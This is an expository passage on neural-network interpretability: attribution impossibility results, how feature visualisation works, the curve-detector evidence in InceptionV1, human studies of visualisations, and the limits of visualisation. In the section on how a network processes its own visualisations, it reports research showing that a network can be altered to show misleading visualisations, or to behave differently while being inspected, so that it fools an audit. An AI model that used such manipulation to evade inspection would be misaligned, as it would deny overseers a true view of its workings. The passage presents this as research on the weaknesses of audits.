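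*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) generalises this. For any complete and linear method, and any class of models about as flexible as neural networks, there are cases in which no rule based only on the credits beats random guessing at telling which of two ways a model behaves near an input. The theorem covers practical questions such as whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature, or what a rejected loan applicant should change.

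This worst-case result proves that misleading cases exist, but not that they are common in trained networks. It does not apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete, but the gradient can also mislead. At (9, 1), the small network's slope for x₂ is −0.0019, and integrated gradients from (0, 0) also gives x₂ a credit of −0.0019. Both methods suggest that x₂ is irrelevant, although setting it to 0 raises the output by 0.758.

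Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding first what one wants to know, then running the model on inputs chosen to find it out. Here a single run at (9, 0) is enough. An applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help can ask the bank to run the model with one. This method works equally well for ordinary programs and requires no gradients, but someone has to think of the right question.

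*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) counts an explanation as informative only if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be computing. By this standard, the gradient at a point is uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable, because differentiable functions with that gradient can take almost any values elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative only with further assumptions, such as a limit on how quickly it can change.

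## Feature visualisation: how it works and what it found in vision networks

Feature visualisation makes an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a vision network by following the gradient of that activation for thousands of small steps. The method resembles an adversarial attack, except that it starts from noise instead of a photograph and usually targets a unit inside the network instead of a wrong label.

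### The algorithm

Training changes the weights and leaves the examples alone. Feature visualisation changes the image and leaves the weights alone:

1. Choose a target, such as a unit, and write a(x) for its activation on the image x.
2. Fill x with random noise.
3. Run the network on x and compute the score a(x) − λP(x), where P(x) is a penalty for unnatural images and λ sets its strength.
4. Use backpropagation to find the slope of the score for every pixel, and replace x with x + η × (the gradient of the score), where η is a small step size.
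5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 repetitions for most of its images. It usually targeted a channel, which consists of the copies of one unit at every position in the image. The target can also be a single copy, a direction in activation space or a whole layer. For a label such as "dog", maximising the raw score gave better pictures than maximising the probability the network computes from it. One likely reason is that the easiest way to raise the probability of "dog" is often to lower the scores of all the other labels.

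The ReLU unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and bias 1 is simple enough to work out by hand. While the unit is on, its activation is 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 1 and its gradient is (0.5, −1) at every input. Gradient ascent would therefore raise x₁ and lower x₂ for ever, so we have to limit the input, for example to a length of 1. A weighted sum is largest when the input points in the same direction as the weights, so the best input is the weight vector divided by its length:

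> (0.5, −1)/√1.25 = (0.447, −0.894), with activation 2.118.

For a linear unit, the visualisation is a rescaled copy of the weights. Researchers can skip the optimisation for first-layer units and display the weights as a picture. In deeper layers, the gradient changes as earlier units switch on and off, and gradient ascent may stop at an image that no small change improves, although a very different image would activate the unit more.

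The ascent can also fail to start. For the inputs 2 and 3, the unit is off and small changes don't switch it on, so the gradient is zero and step 4 changes nothing. The investigator can start from different noise, or maximise the weighted sum instead of the activation. Lucid, the software that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert released with their article, can pass gradients back through inactive ReLU units as if they were on.

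### Getting a picture instead of noise

Without a penalty or some other constraint, the method produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly. This happens partly because thousands of tiny pixel changes add up, as they do in adversarial examples.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also blame layers that skip positions. Suppose a layer applies its weights to windows three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time. The windows cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on, so every second pixel belongs to two windows and the others to one. A pixel's slope is the sum of the contributions from its windows, so pixels in two windows tend to have larger slopes, which prints a fine grid on the image.

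One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image slightly at each step. This removes noise but also discourages real edges. If the penalty is the sum of squared differences, a row of ten pixels that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 has a penalty of 9 × 0.2² = 0.36, while a row with one clean edge from 0 to 1 has a penalty of 1.

Random transformations damage edges less. Before each step, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's windows gets a different gradient each time, and the effects mostly cancel. A large shape still activates the unit after a small shift, so each step keeps strengthening it.

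Another approach, the Fourier parameterisation, uses gradient ascent to adjust the strengths of waves instead of the values of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of different widths and angles. The method multiplies each wave by a scale that reflects how strong it usually is in photographs, where broad waves are usually much stronger than fine ones. A wave with scale s then changes s² times as fast as it would under plain gradient ascent on pixels. If the scale is inversely proportional to the fineness of the stripes, stripes ten times as broad change 100 times as fast.

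This doesn't change which image has the highest score. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether it only speeds up the ascent or also leads to different local maxima. They treat colours in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph tend to rise and fall together.

The strongest constraint is a second network that has learned what photographs look like. It produces the most realistic images, but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the second one.

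Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced MACO in 2023 because older methods worked poorly on deeper networks. MACO fixes the strength of every wave in the image at its average in natural images and lets gradient ascent change only the phases, which determine where the light and dark stripes fall. This prevents fine noise from dominating the image. VITAL, which Ada Gorgun, Bernt Schiele and Jonas Fischer published in 2025, adjusts the image so that the statistics of its activations in the network are closer to those of real photographs. These methods produce more natural pictures by adding information about photographs that the unit itself doesn't contain.

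A single picture can also mislead because it shows only one of the things that activate a unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimise several images together and add a diversity term, which lowers the score when the images resemble one another. For one unit in the middle of the network, the ordinary method produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, but they all showed fur. Photographs that activate the unit broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. However, the diversity term can also introduce eyes or other details that have nothing to do with the unit, simply to make the images differ.

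Photographs show more variety than optimised images, but they don't separate what activates a unit from what happens to appear alongside it. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate one curve detector show clocks, while gradient ascent on the same unit produces a curve without a clock.

### What the units of InceptionV1 respond to

Most of this work used InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which Google researchers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Google Research's announcement of *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression from edges through textures and patterns to parts of objects. The layers named "mixed" in this table contain several parallel groups of units.

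| Layer | Examples of what its units respond to |
|---|---|
| First and second convolutional layers | Edges at particular angles |
| Third convolutional layer | Small concentric curves; lines with short strokes across them |
| mixed3a | Early, less selective curves; boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas |
| mixed3b | Curves at particular angles |
| mixed4a | Fur; spirals; the rims of cups and pans |
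| mixed4c | Cars |
| mixed5a | Several kinds of ball |

The network learned to detect these features, such as curves and fur, even though training rewarded it only for choosing the right category.

Researchers could have expected some of these features, because neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in animal brains. But they had not expected units that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) studies these units, which probably help the network find the outlines of objects against a blurred background. Their discovery is evidence against the suspicion that people who study visualisations find only what they were already looking for.

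Some units have no single description. For example, one unit in mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

### The evidence for curve detectors

The best-studied units in InceptionV1 are ten curve detectors in mixed3b, each responding to curves facing a particular way. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiments on the units' behaviour, which provide the first four kinds.

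Feature visualisation of these units always produced curves, even with a diversity term that encouraged varied images. Cammarata and colleagues regard this as evidence that curves cause the units to activate, because gradient ascent added everything in the image to increase activation. That reasoning is slightly too strong, since the constraints that suppress noise also shape the image.

The second kind of evidence comes from photographs. Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly each activated unit 3b:379. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and patches without a curve. The patches that activated the unit most were nearly all curves, and those with the most negative weighted sums had curves facing another way.

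However, the unit activates for only about 11% of patches, and usually weakly. Patches with curves or imperfect curves account for 55% of its total activation. Many of the other patches contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but he and his colleagues found these using a visualisation of what had activated the unit, so the test was no longer blind. They also did not report what share of the curves in the photographs the unit detects, because labelling errors would dominate the result.

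Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem. Cammarata and colleagues varied the angle, radius, colour and background of simple drawings and recorded the activations. Some drawings activated a unit 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and most changes of colour made little difference. They responded more weakly to sharp corners. Barely visible changes to a drawing could also shift the activation by several standard deviations.

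For the fourth test, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one of the units. As that unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next angle rose. Together the ten units cover most of the circle, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other units, which respond to curves at two different angles, help fill the gaps.

The last three kinds of evidence come from the weights. Each curve detector gets most of its input from simpler line and curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights from one of these simpler detectors form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each nearby position. When the simpler detector responds to curves at the same angle, the positive weights form an arc, with zero or small negative weights around it.

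Suppose, for example, that the weights are 0.4 at five positions along the arc and −0.1 at the other twenty. If the early detector has an activation of 1 at each of the five positions on the arc, the total is 5 × 0.4 = 2. If the five activations instead lie along a line that meets the arc only once, the total is 0.4 − 4 × 0.1 = 0. The weights from early detectors for the opposite angle are negative along the arc, so curves facing the wrong way lower the total.

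The pattern of weights rotates from one curve detector to the next, matching the angle of the curve each one detects. The grids simplify the network slightly by combining two successive steps and leaving out the ReLU between them. The researchers don't understand the role of many small weights.

The sixth kind of evidence is the weights leading out of the curve detectors. They connect the detectors to units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, all of which could plausibly use curves.

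For the seventh, Olah wrote a replacement by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that he set every weight according to the algorithm the team had read from the network, without copying the trained values. The original circuit has around 50,000 weights, but many are rotated versions of others, so there is about 50 times less to understand. The hand-made units respond approximately as the trained ones do across a range of angles and radii, although they handle colour and texture less well.

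This is the most convincing of the seven, because someone who had only found a plausible explanation of some pictures could not have written working weights. It shows that the team understood the main algorithm, though not everything the trained weights do.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten units but spent months. They say they had understood the basics at first glance.

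### How the network assembles a dog or a car

The 2017 feature visualisations showed what activated individual units. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) acknowledged that these images did not show how the units contribute to what the network does. Researchers have to follow the weights through several layers to find that out.

The car detector in mixed4c, for example, receives input from separate units in the previous layer for windows, car bodies and wheels. The windows have positive weights at the top of the detector's field of view and negative ones at the bottom, while the wheels have the reverse. The car body has positive weights, especially in the lower part. We can predict from these weights, without running the network, that a picture with the wheels above the windows should activate the unit less than an ordinary car. In the next layer, the information about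 cars is spread over several units that mainly respond to dogs, and there is no single car detector.

The circuit for dog heads spans four layers. Olah and colleagues found one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, with negative weights between the two. Later units respond to either direction. The researchers were surprised that training had produced this circuit, because a unit that added up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they occurred would have been a much simpler way to detect dogs.

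*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) prunes a network to only the weights that a unit needs for a chosen set of images. For a circle detector, this left different sets of weights for arcs at different angles, but a shared set for large and small arcs at the same angle. This supports the idea that the network builds circles from curves, and the method doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a picture.

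### Three claims and later work on the same network

From examples like these, Olah and colleagues drew three general claims, which they call speculative:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, which may or may not be single units.
- Weights connect features to form circuits, which people can study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when they are trained for different tasks.

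Olah and colleagues modelled their three claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They say they have only anecdotal evidence for their own third claim, universality. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four different architectures, and some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on scenes instead of objects, but they had not compared whole circuits.

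Units with several meanings were the main obstacle to the second claim. If two connected units have five meanings each, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. Researchers have since tried to separate the meanings with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the early layers. It recovered the known curve detectors and found additional ones at angles between them, some of which came from units that had previously looked uninterpretable. The layer therefore represented curves at those angles even though the list of curve-detecting units had gaps. This supports the first claim, provided that features are understood as directions and not as individual units. For later layers, *Uncovering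 Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) used the same approach to trace connections between features that unit-based analysis had struggled with.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose a larger change, using groups of directions instead of single ones. They report that the curve detectors all read from one continuous structure, which they call a curve manifold. The simplest version would be a circle. The network could store a curve's angle θ as the two numbers cos θ and sin θ. A weighted sum of these can produce cos(θ − 36°), which is largest for curves at 36°, and a negative bias with a ReLU removes the weaker responses. Ten units could divide up the circle this way, but so could eight or thirty, and no particular angle would be special.

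The manifold is more complicated than a circle because it has further components, such as cos 2θ, that complete more than one cycle as θ makes a full turn. On this account, the feature is the angle of the curve, and the separate detectors measure it. The list of curve detectors was incomplete because there was no definite number of them to find.

The evidence for the general method is mixed. On artificial data, groups of directions recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each hidden factor, against about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But Fel and colleagues generated these data from the model that their method assumes. The result shows that the method works if networks store features as manifolds, but how often they do is still unknown. None of this later work tests universality, since most of it re-examines the same network.

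### How to find inputs for ordinary programs

Programmers also search for inputs that have a particular effect inside a program. Usually they want to make a certain line run, because an unexpected input that reaches it may cause a crash. If a program crashes when 3x + 1 = 22, where x is a 32-bit whole number, each randomly chosen x has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of triggering the crash.

Fuzzers improve on this by changing inputs at random, keeping those that make new parts of the program run, and changing them further. In 2014 Michał Zalewski ran his fuzzer AFL on a program that opens JPEG images, starting from a text file with the word "hello". After about six hours on an eight-core computer, AFL had produced a valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide. AFL had no gradient to follow and no information about the JPEG format.

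Fuzzers have trouble with conditions like 3x + 1 = 22, because every wrong x takes the same path through the program. Symbolic execution treats x as an unknown, collects the conditions along a path and gives them to a solver, which returns x = 7. This is similar to translating a ReLU network into a formula and has the same weakness, because each additional if-statement can double the number of paths.

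A third option is to create a slope where the program has none. Angora, a fuzzer by Peng Chen and Hao Chen (2018), replaces a condition with a measure of how far the program is from meeting it. Here the measure could be the difference between 3x + 1 and 22, which is 9 for x = 10 and 6 for x = 9. Angora estimates the slope from such runs and changes x to reduce the difference. A vision network doesn't need this step because most of its activations already change gradually.

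The two fields also use the input for different purposes. A programmer can normally read the target line and wants to know whether any input reaches it. An investigator can easily activate a unit but has to infer from the picture what the activation stands for. An input that reaches a line proves that the line is reachable, but a picture of a curve is only one piece of evidence that a unit detects curves, so the study of ten units needed six others.

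A network can also be as hard to analyse as the worst program. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, in which the last unit activates only if 16 bytes computed by the network all match a target. If only 15 match, the activation is still zero, and so is its gradient. One solver, Alex, spent hours tracing connections by hand without finding a part he could interpret. Feature visualisation works on InceptionV1 partly because the network was trained by gradient descent, which also needs nonzero gradients.

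## Tests of whether feature visualisations explain a network's behaviour

If a picture explains what activates a unit, people who have seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to other images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this for units in InceptionV1.

### Choosing between two photographs

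In each trial, participants saw two photographs, one that activated a certain channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. They had to choose the one that activated it strongly, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. To help them, the screen also showed nine reference images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These were either feature visualisations, made with the 2017 method, or other photographs. A control condition had no reference images.

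The first experiment had ten participants. They did little better than guessing without reference images, but were right 82% of the time with visualisations and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. They were also more confident with photographs than with visualisations, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with visualisations and 91% with photographs. People who knew about vision networks did no better than people who didn't. With a single reference image instead of eighteen, accuracy fell to about 65% for visualisations and 73% for photographs.

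Borowski and colleagues compared hand-picked channels with random ones to test sceptics' suspicion that published visualisations look convincing because researchers pick the best ones. The hand-picked channels were slightly easier to interpret, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison may have favoured photographs, because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is reasonable for a classifier used only on photographs, but the experiments did not include drawings or deliberately altered images, for which visualisations might be the better guide.

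### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualisation had claimed, more specifically, that visualisations, unlike photographs, leave out things that merely appear alongside a feature, such as the clocks in photographs that activate a curve detector. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention.

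They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over about a sixth of the image. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. The study covered 18 units of InceptionV1 and had 50 online participants in each of five conditions:

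| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% to 67% |

Every kind of reference image helped a little, and none was significantly better than another. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants, so carelessness or unclear instructions can't explain the low scores.

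People could reach 60% without any help because the important part of a photograph is often obvious. In fact, a rule that always chooses the copy whose square covers the area with less contrast is right 63% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests a measure that allows for this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. For visualisations, this is

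> 67% − 60% = 7 percentage points

in the covering task, but about 32 points in the first experiment with pairs of photographs. The same kind of picture can therefore be useful for one question and nearly useless for another.

Some questions were also very hard because the two copies activated the unit almost equally, and people did better when the difference was larger. A fixed-size square may also cover more than the part that matters. These problems make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but the comparison between conditions is fair because every group judged the same pairs.

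The researchers also repeated the earlier experiment online, with 260 participants and some of the same units. Accuracy was 65% with visualisations and 84% with photographs. Across the three versions of that experiment, accuracy was 10, 19 and 19 percentage points higher with photographs.

### Larger and more accurate networks

InceptionV1 is small by current standards. Larger networks might be easier to understand, since having more units reduces the need for one unit to represent several features. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Some had been trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people did the task with pairs of photographs, and the study covered 767 randomly chosen units.

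With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but units in the more accurate networks were no easier to predict. People did slightly worse on the newest designs than on InceptionV1. With visualisations, people tended to be less accurate on the networks that classified images more accurately. Photographs helped people more than visualisations did for every network on which the researchers tested both.

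Part of that decline could be due to the visualisation method, which its developers had tuned mostly on InceptionV1. The researchers adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but they couldn't revisit every setting. They made no visualisations for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them.

They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of those with the most extreme activations. These photographs still activate the unit more than about 99% of photographs do, but accuracy with visualisations fell almost to 50%. Accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply.

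This is the most damaging of the results from tests on people, because a network in use rarely sees the most extreme images. One possible explanation is that a unit's strongest activations come from one feature and its moderate activations from another. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because the activations from two features could easily overlap. In the curve detector that Cammarata studied, nearly all of the strongest activations came from curves, but many of the weaker ones did not.

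### Tests without human participants

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore published their data, including 76,000 responses that had passed their quality checks, to help others develop automatic measures. They also tested whether a unit is easier to predict if it activates in one small part of the image or if it activates rarely, but neither property was a useful guide. In 2024 Zimmermann, David Klindt and Wieland Brendel published a measure that needs no human participants.

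*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes converting each unit's example images into representations of their meaning, then measuring how clear their common theme is and whether they fall into several distinct themes. The paper also checks these measures against human judgement in user studies. But if the examples are the images that activate a unit most, even a perfect clarity score doesn't show what causes the moderate activations, which people found hard to predict.

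Most automatic tests for language models check a description in words instead of a picture. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains, a language model looks at what activates a feature and writes a description. The test then scores how well the description predicts activations and combines the scores of many features. OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023 using GPT-4, and a later system from the research group EleutherAI costs about 150 times less to run. Like the human studies, these tests judge explanations by predictions, but a description that helps a language model may not help a person.

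### How a network processes its own visualisations

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined how the network responds to visualisations, rather than how people do. It showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show unrelated pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs falls by less than half a percentage point. Visualisations are therefore poor evidence in an audit if the network's developer may have something to hide.

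Most developers have no such intention, so the more important experiment used an unaltered InceptionV1 and examined units in its last layer, where each unit's role is known because training assigned it a category. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. A picture of paws, for instance, should activate any units that detect paws.

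Geirhos and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest for each of two images, then compares the rankings. The result is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For every layer, they calculated three averages:

- *c*, the correlation between photographs of the same category, such as two cats;
- *d*, the correlation between photographs of different categories, such as a cat and an aeroplane;
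- *v*, the correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same category.

They then put the visualisations on a scale from 0 to 1:

> (v − d) / (c − d).

If *c* were 0.4, *d* 0.2 and *v* 0.25, for example, the score would be 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. A score of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its category as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does.

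In the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0. The activations for a visualisation of "cat" resembled those for photographs of cats about as much as the activations for photographs of flowers or pizzas did. The score rose in the last third. Some rise near the end is expected, because gradient ascent optimises each visualisation to activate a unit in the last layer.

The low scores continued into the middle layers, where researchers had found detectors for parts of objects. Low scores in the first few layers alone would not matter much, since a visualisation may have unusual colours and textures but still show the right objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes visualisations and photographs along different paths, and that visualisations therefore don't explain how it processes photographs. They also suggest that this may be why people learn more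 from photographs.

A reviewer asked whether visualisations might score badly only because they are unlike anything in the training data. The researchers recalculated *c* and *d* with two other collections of photographs, one containing only categories the network never learned. Photographs of the same category in these collections still resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. This shows that unfamiliar photographs can activate similar units, but visualisations may still score badly because they are much stranger than any photograph. Comparing photographs of cats with drawings of cats would have been a more direct test.

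The measurement method may also explain part of the result. The correlation treats each position in the image separately, so the largest layer contributes 802,816 values (64 channels at 112 × 112 positions). Photographs of cats often have one cat near the middle. If a visualisation scatters eyes and patches of fur over the whole image, it may activate the same detectors in different places and still get a low score. Averaging each channel over all positions before correlating would show how much this matters.

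The experiment used ten categories, with ten visualisations for each. The researchers estimated that comparing photographs across all 1,000 categories in full would have taken about 1,800 years. The experiment also covered only the last layer of one network, so it doesn't show whether visualisations of earlier units, such as the curve detectors, have the same problem.

A high score does not guarantee that a visualisation is correct either. Suppose every training photograph of a cow also shows grass, and the "cow" unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass the test but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

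### What a maximum reveals about a function

Better software might produce visualisations that do well on this test. Geirhos and colleagues also prove a theorem about what anyone could learn from a perfect one. They treat a unit as a function *f* that gives every image a number from 0 to 1. A perfect visualisation consists of the image with the highest value, the image with the lowest, and both values. Understanding the unit reliably means being able to predict *f(x)* for any other image *x* from this information. They consider three versions of this goal: predicting the exact value, predicting it within a chosen error, and telling only whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

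If a unit's values run from 0 to 1, a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. According to the theorem, no method of predicting a neural network's values from visualisations can guarantee a smaller error. For any method and any visualisation, there is a possible unit with exactly that visualisation for which the prediction is wrong by half the range on some image.

A "photograph" with a single pixel is enough to show why. Let *x* be its brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and consider two units:

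> p(x) = 0.2 ReLU(x) + 1.6 ReLU(x − 0.5)
> q(x) = 1.8 ReLU(x) − 1.6 ReLU(x − 0.5)

| Brightness x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(x) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| q(x) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum at black and their maximum at white, but they differ everywhere in between. Gradient ascent ends at a white pixel in both cases, so the visualisations are identical. For a medium grey, the first unit gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.9. Someone who has seen only the visualisations can't tell which unit they are looking at. The guess with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 for either unit. The theorem's proof uses a more extreme pair, in which one function is still 0 at medium grey and the other is already 1.

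General neural networks fail the test because they can compute both functions in such a pair. Knowing that the network went through training doesn't help, since for each function there are data on which perfect training would produce it. Geirhos and colleagues then ask how much we would have to know about a function in advance for its visualisation to be a reliable guide:

| What we know about the function | Can we predict its value, exactly or approximately? | Can we tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
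|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It never changes faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is piecewise linear | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as its inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex, meaning that it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| It is linear with several inputs | No | No |
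| It is linear with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" in this table means that there is no guarantee. Some linear functions with two inputs can be recovered exactly from a visualisation, but others can't. For example, the functions

> 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1). At (1, 1) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Because each pixel has its own limits, gradient ascent pushes every pixel to one end of its range, which reveals whether its weight is positive or negative but not how large it is. If we limit the length of the whole input instead, as in the worked example for a single ReLU unit, the best input is proportional to the weights. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly note that a suitable penalty could make linear functions predictable. What a visualisation reveals therefore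 depends partly on the constraint that the investigator chooses.

The theorem applies to people who have only the visualisation. Anyone who can run the two one-pixel units at medium grey, or read their weights, can tell them apart immediately. Similarly, a programmer who knows only which input makes an ordinary program return its largest number can infer little about what it returns for other inputs, but they can run it again or read the code.

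The same reasoning applies to photographs. Two units can have the same ten most activating photographs and respond differently to all the rest, so the theorem can't explain why people do better with photographs than with visualisations.

People in the experiments did better than chance, which is consistent with the theorem because it concerns only the worst case. Even if people predict correctly for every unit that training produces, the theorem implies only that for each such unit there is another possible unit with the same visualisation for which they would be wrong. Nobody knows how often training produces such misleading units. The experiments with slightly harder photographs suggest that, away from the extremes, visualisations are often of little help even for ordinary trained networks.

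### Visualisations as hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that it was never supposed to work alone. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that by itself it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues think it is useful for exploring a network but should not be used to confirm a conclusion. They recommend always combining it with other methods, including looking at photographs from the dataset.

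Looking at both photographs and visualisations isn't enough. In the covering experiment, the group that saw five photographs and four visualisations for each unit did no better than the groups that saw only one kind of image. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that someone can manipulate a network so that misleading photographs activate a unit most.

It is more useful to treat a visualisation as a guess about what a unit detects, and then test it. Suppose the picture seems to show fur. Any of three tests could show that the guess is wrong. An investigator can collect photographs with and without fur, including many that activate the unit only moderately, and check whether fur predicts the activation. They can cover or replace the fur in a photograph and measure how the activation changes. They can also examine the weights to see whether the unit gets its input from units that detect suitable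 textures.

The work on curve detectors followed this approach, and the other evidence agreed with the visualisations. The drawn curves were especially useful because they showed how the units respond between the extremes, which an image that maximises a unit's activation does not show.

That success is compatible with the human studies because the circumstances were different. In the covering experiment, participants typically spent between four and nine seconds on each question, and they couldn't run the network or see its weights. The curve researchers could do both, and spent months on ten units. They also chose a family of units that already looked understandable, whereas the human studies mostly sampled units at random. A specialist with enough time may learn much more from visualisations than the participants did, but the curve research doesn't show that the same is true of most units.

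All three human studies also tested individual units. If a network stores features as directions across many units, a single unit may be hard to predict even when the features are simple. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023 and noted that people's better-than-chance results show only that looking at single units isn't entirely misguided. Visualising directions, or using newer methods such as MACO, might give better results.

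### Networks that are easier to visualise

Another response is to change the network. Researchers had suggested that training networks to resist adversarial attacks would make their visualisations clearer, with less fine noise. The 2023 comparison included a ResNet-50 trained this way. With visualisations, people predicted its units' responses significantly better than those of every other network except InceptionV1. Photographs still helped much more than visualisations.

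Robust training doesn't make visualisations trustworthy, though. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish visualisations of InceptionV1 from photographs, and it also distinguished the robust network's visualisations from photographs with 99.2% accuracy. A developer could use the difference between the two kinds of image to make the network behave differently during visualisation than on photographs.

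A strict limit on how fast a unit's value can change would let us guarantee how accurate a guess about that value is. Suppose a unit with one input rises from 0 at black to 1 at white, and its slope is never steeper than 1.1. At medium grey its value can be at most 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, and at least 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, so a guess of 0.5 is wrong by at most 0.05. With a limit of 2 or more, the value at medium grey could be anything from 0 to 1.

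Ordinary classifiers are far steeper than that. The invisible change that turned a "panda" into a "gibbon" corresponds to a slope of more than 80. Networks built to be much less steep are usually somewhat less accurate.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether more linear units are easier to understand. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started from photographs that already activated the unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction during gradient ascent. People had found units easier to predict when the gradient turned less in the first few steps (rank correlation −0.36). But the researchers found no relationship between ease of prediction and the straightness of the whole path (correlation 0.02), and they describe the evidence as preliminary.

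They suggest designing or training networks to have more linear units, but have not tried it.

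## What a weight encodes

At its best, feature visualisation shows what activates a unit. A weight connects two units, so a reader can interpret it only after learning what both units represent.

### One number between two activations

Suppose a weight of −1 connects unit A to unit B. If A measures how much fur an image shows and B detects cars, the weight makes fur evidence against a car. If A measures the temperature of a room and B controls a heater, the same weight turns the heater down as the room warms up.

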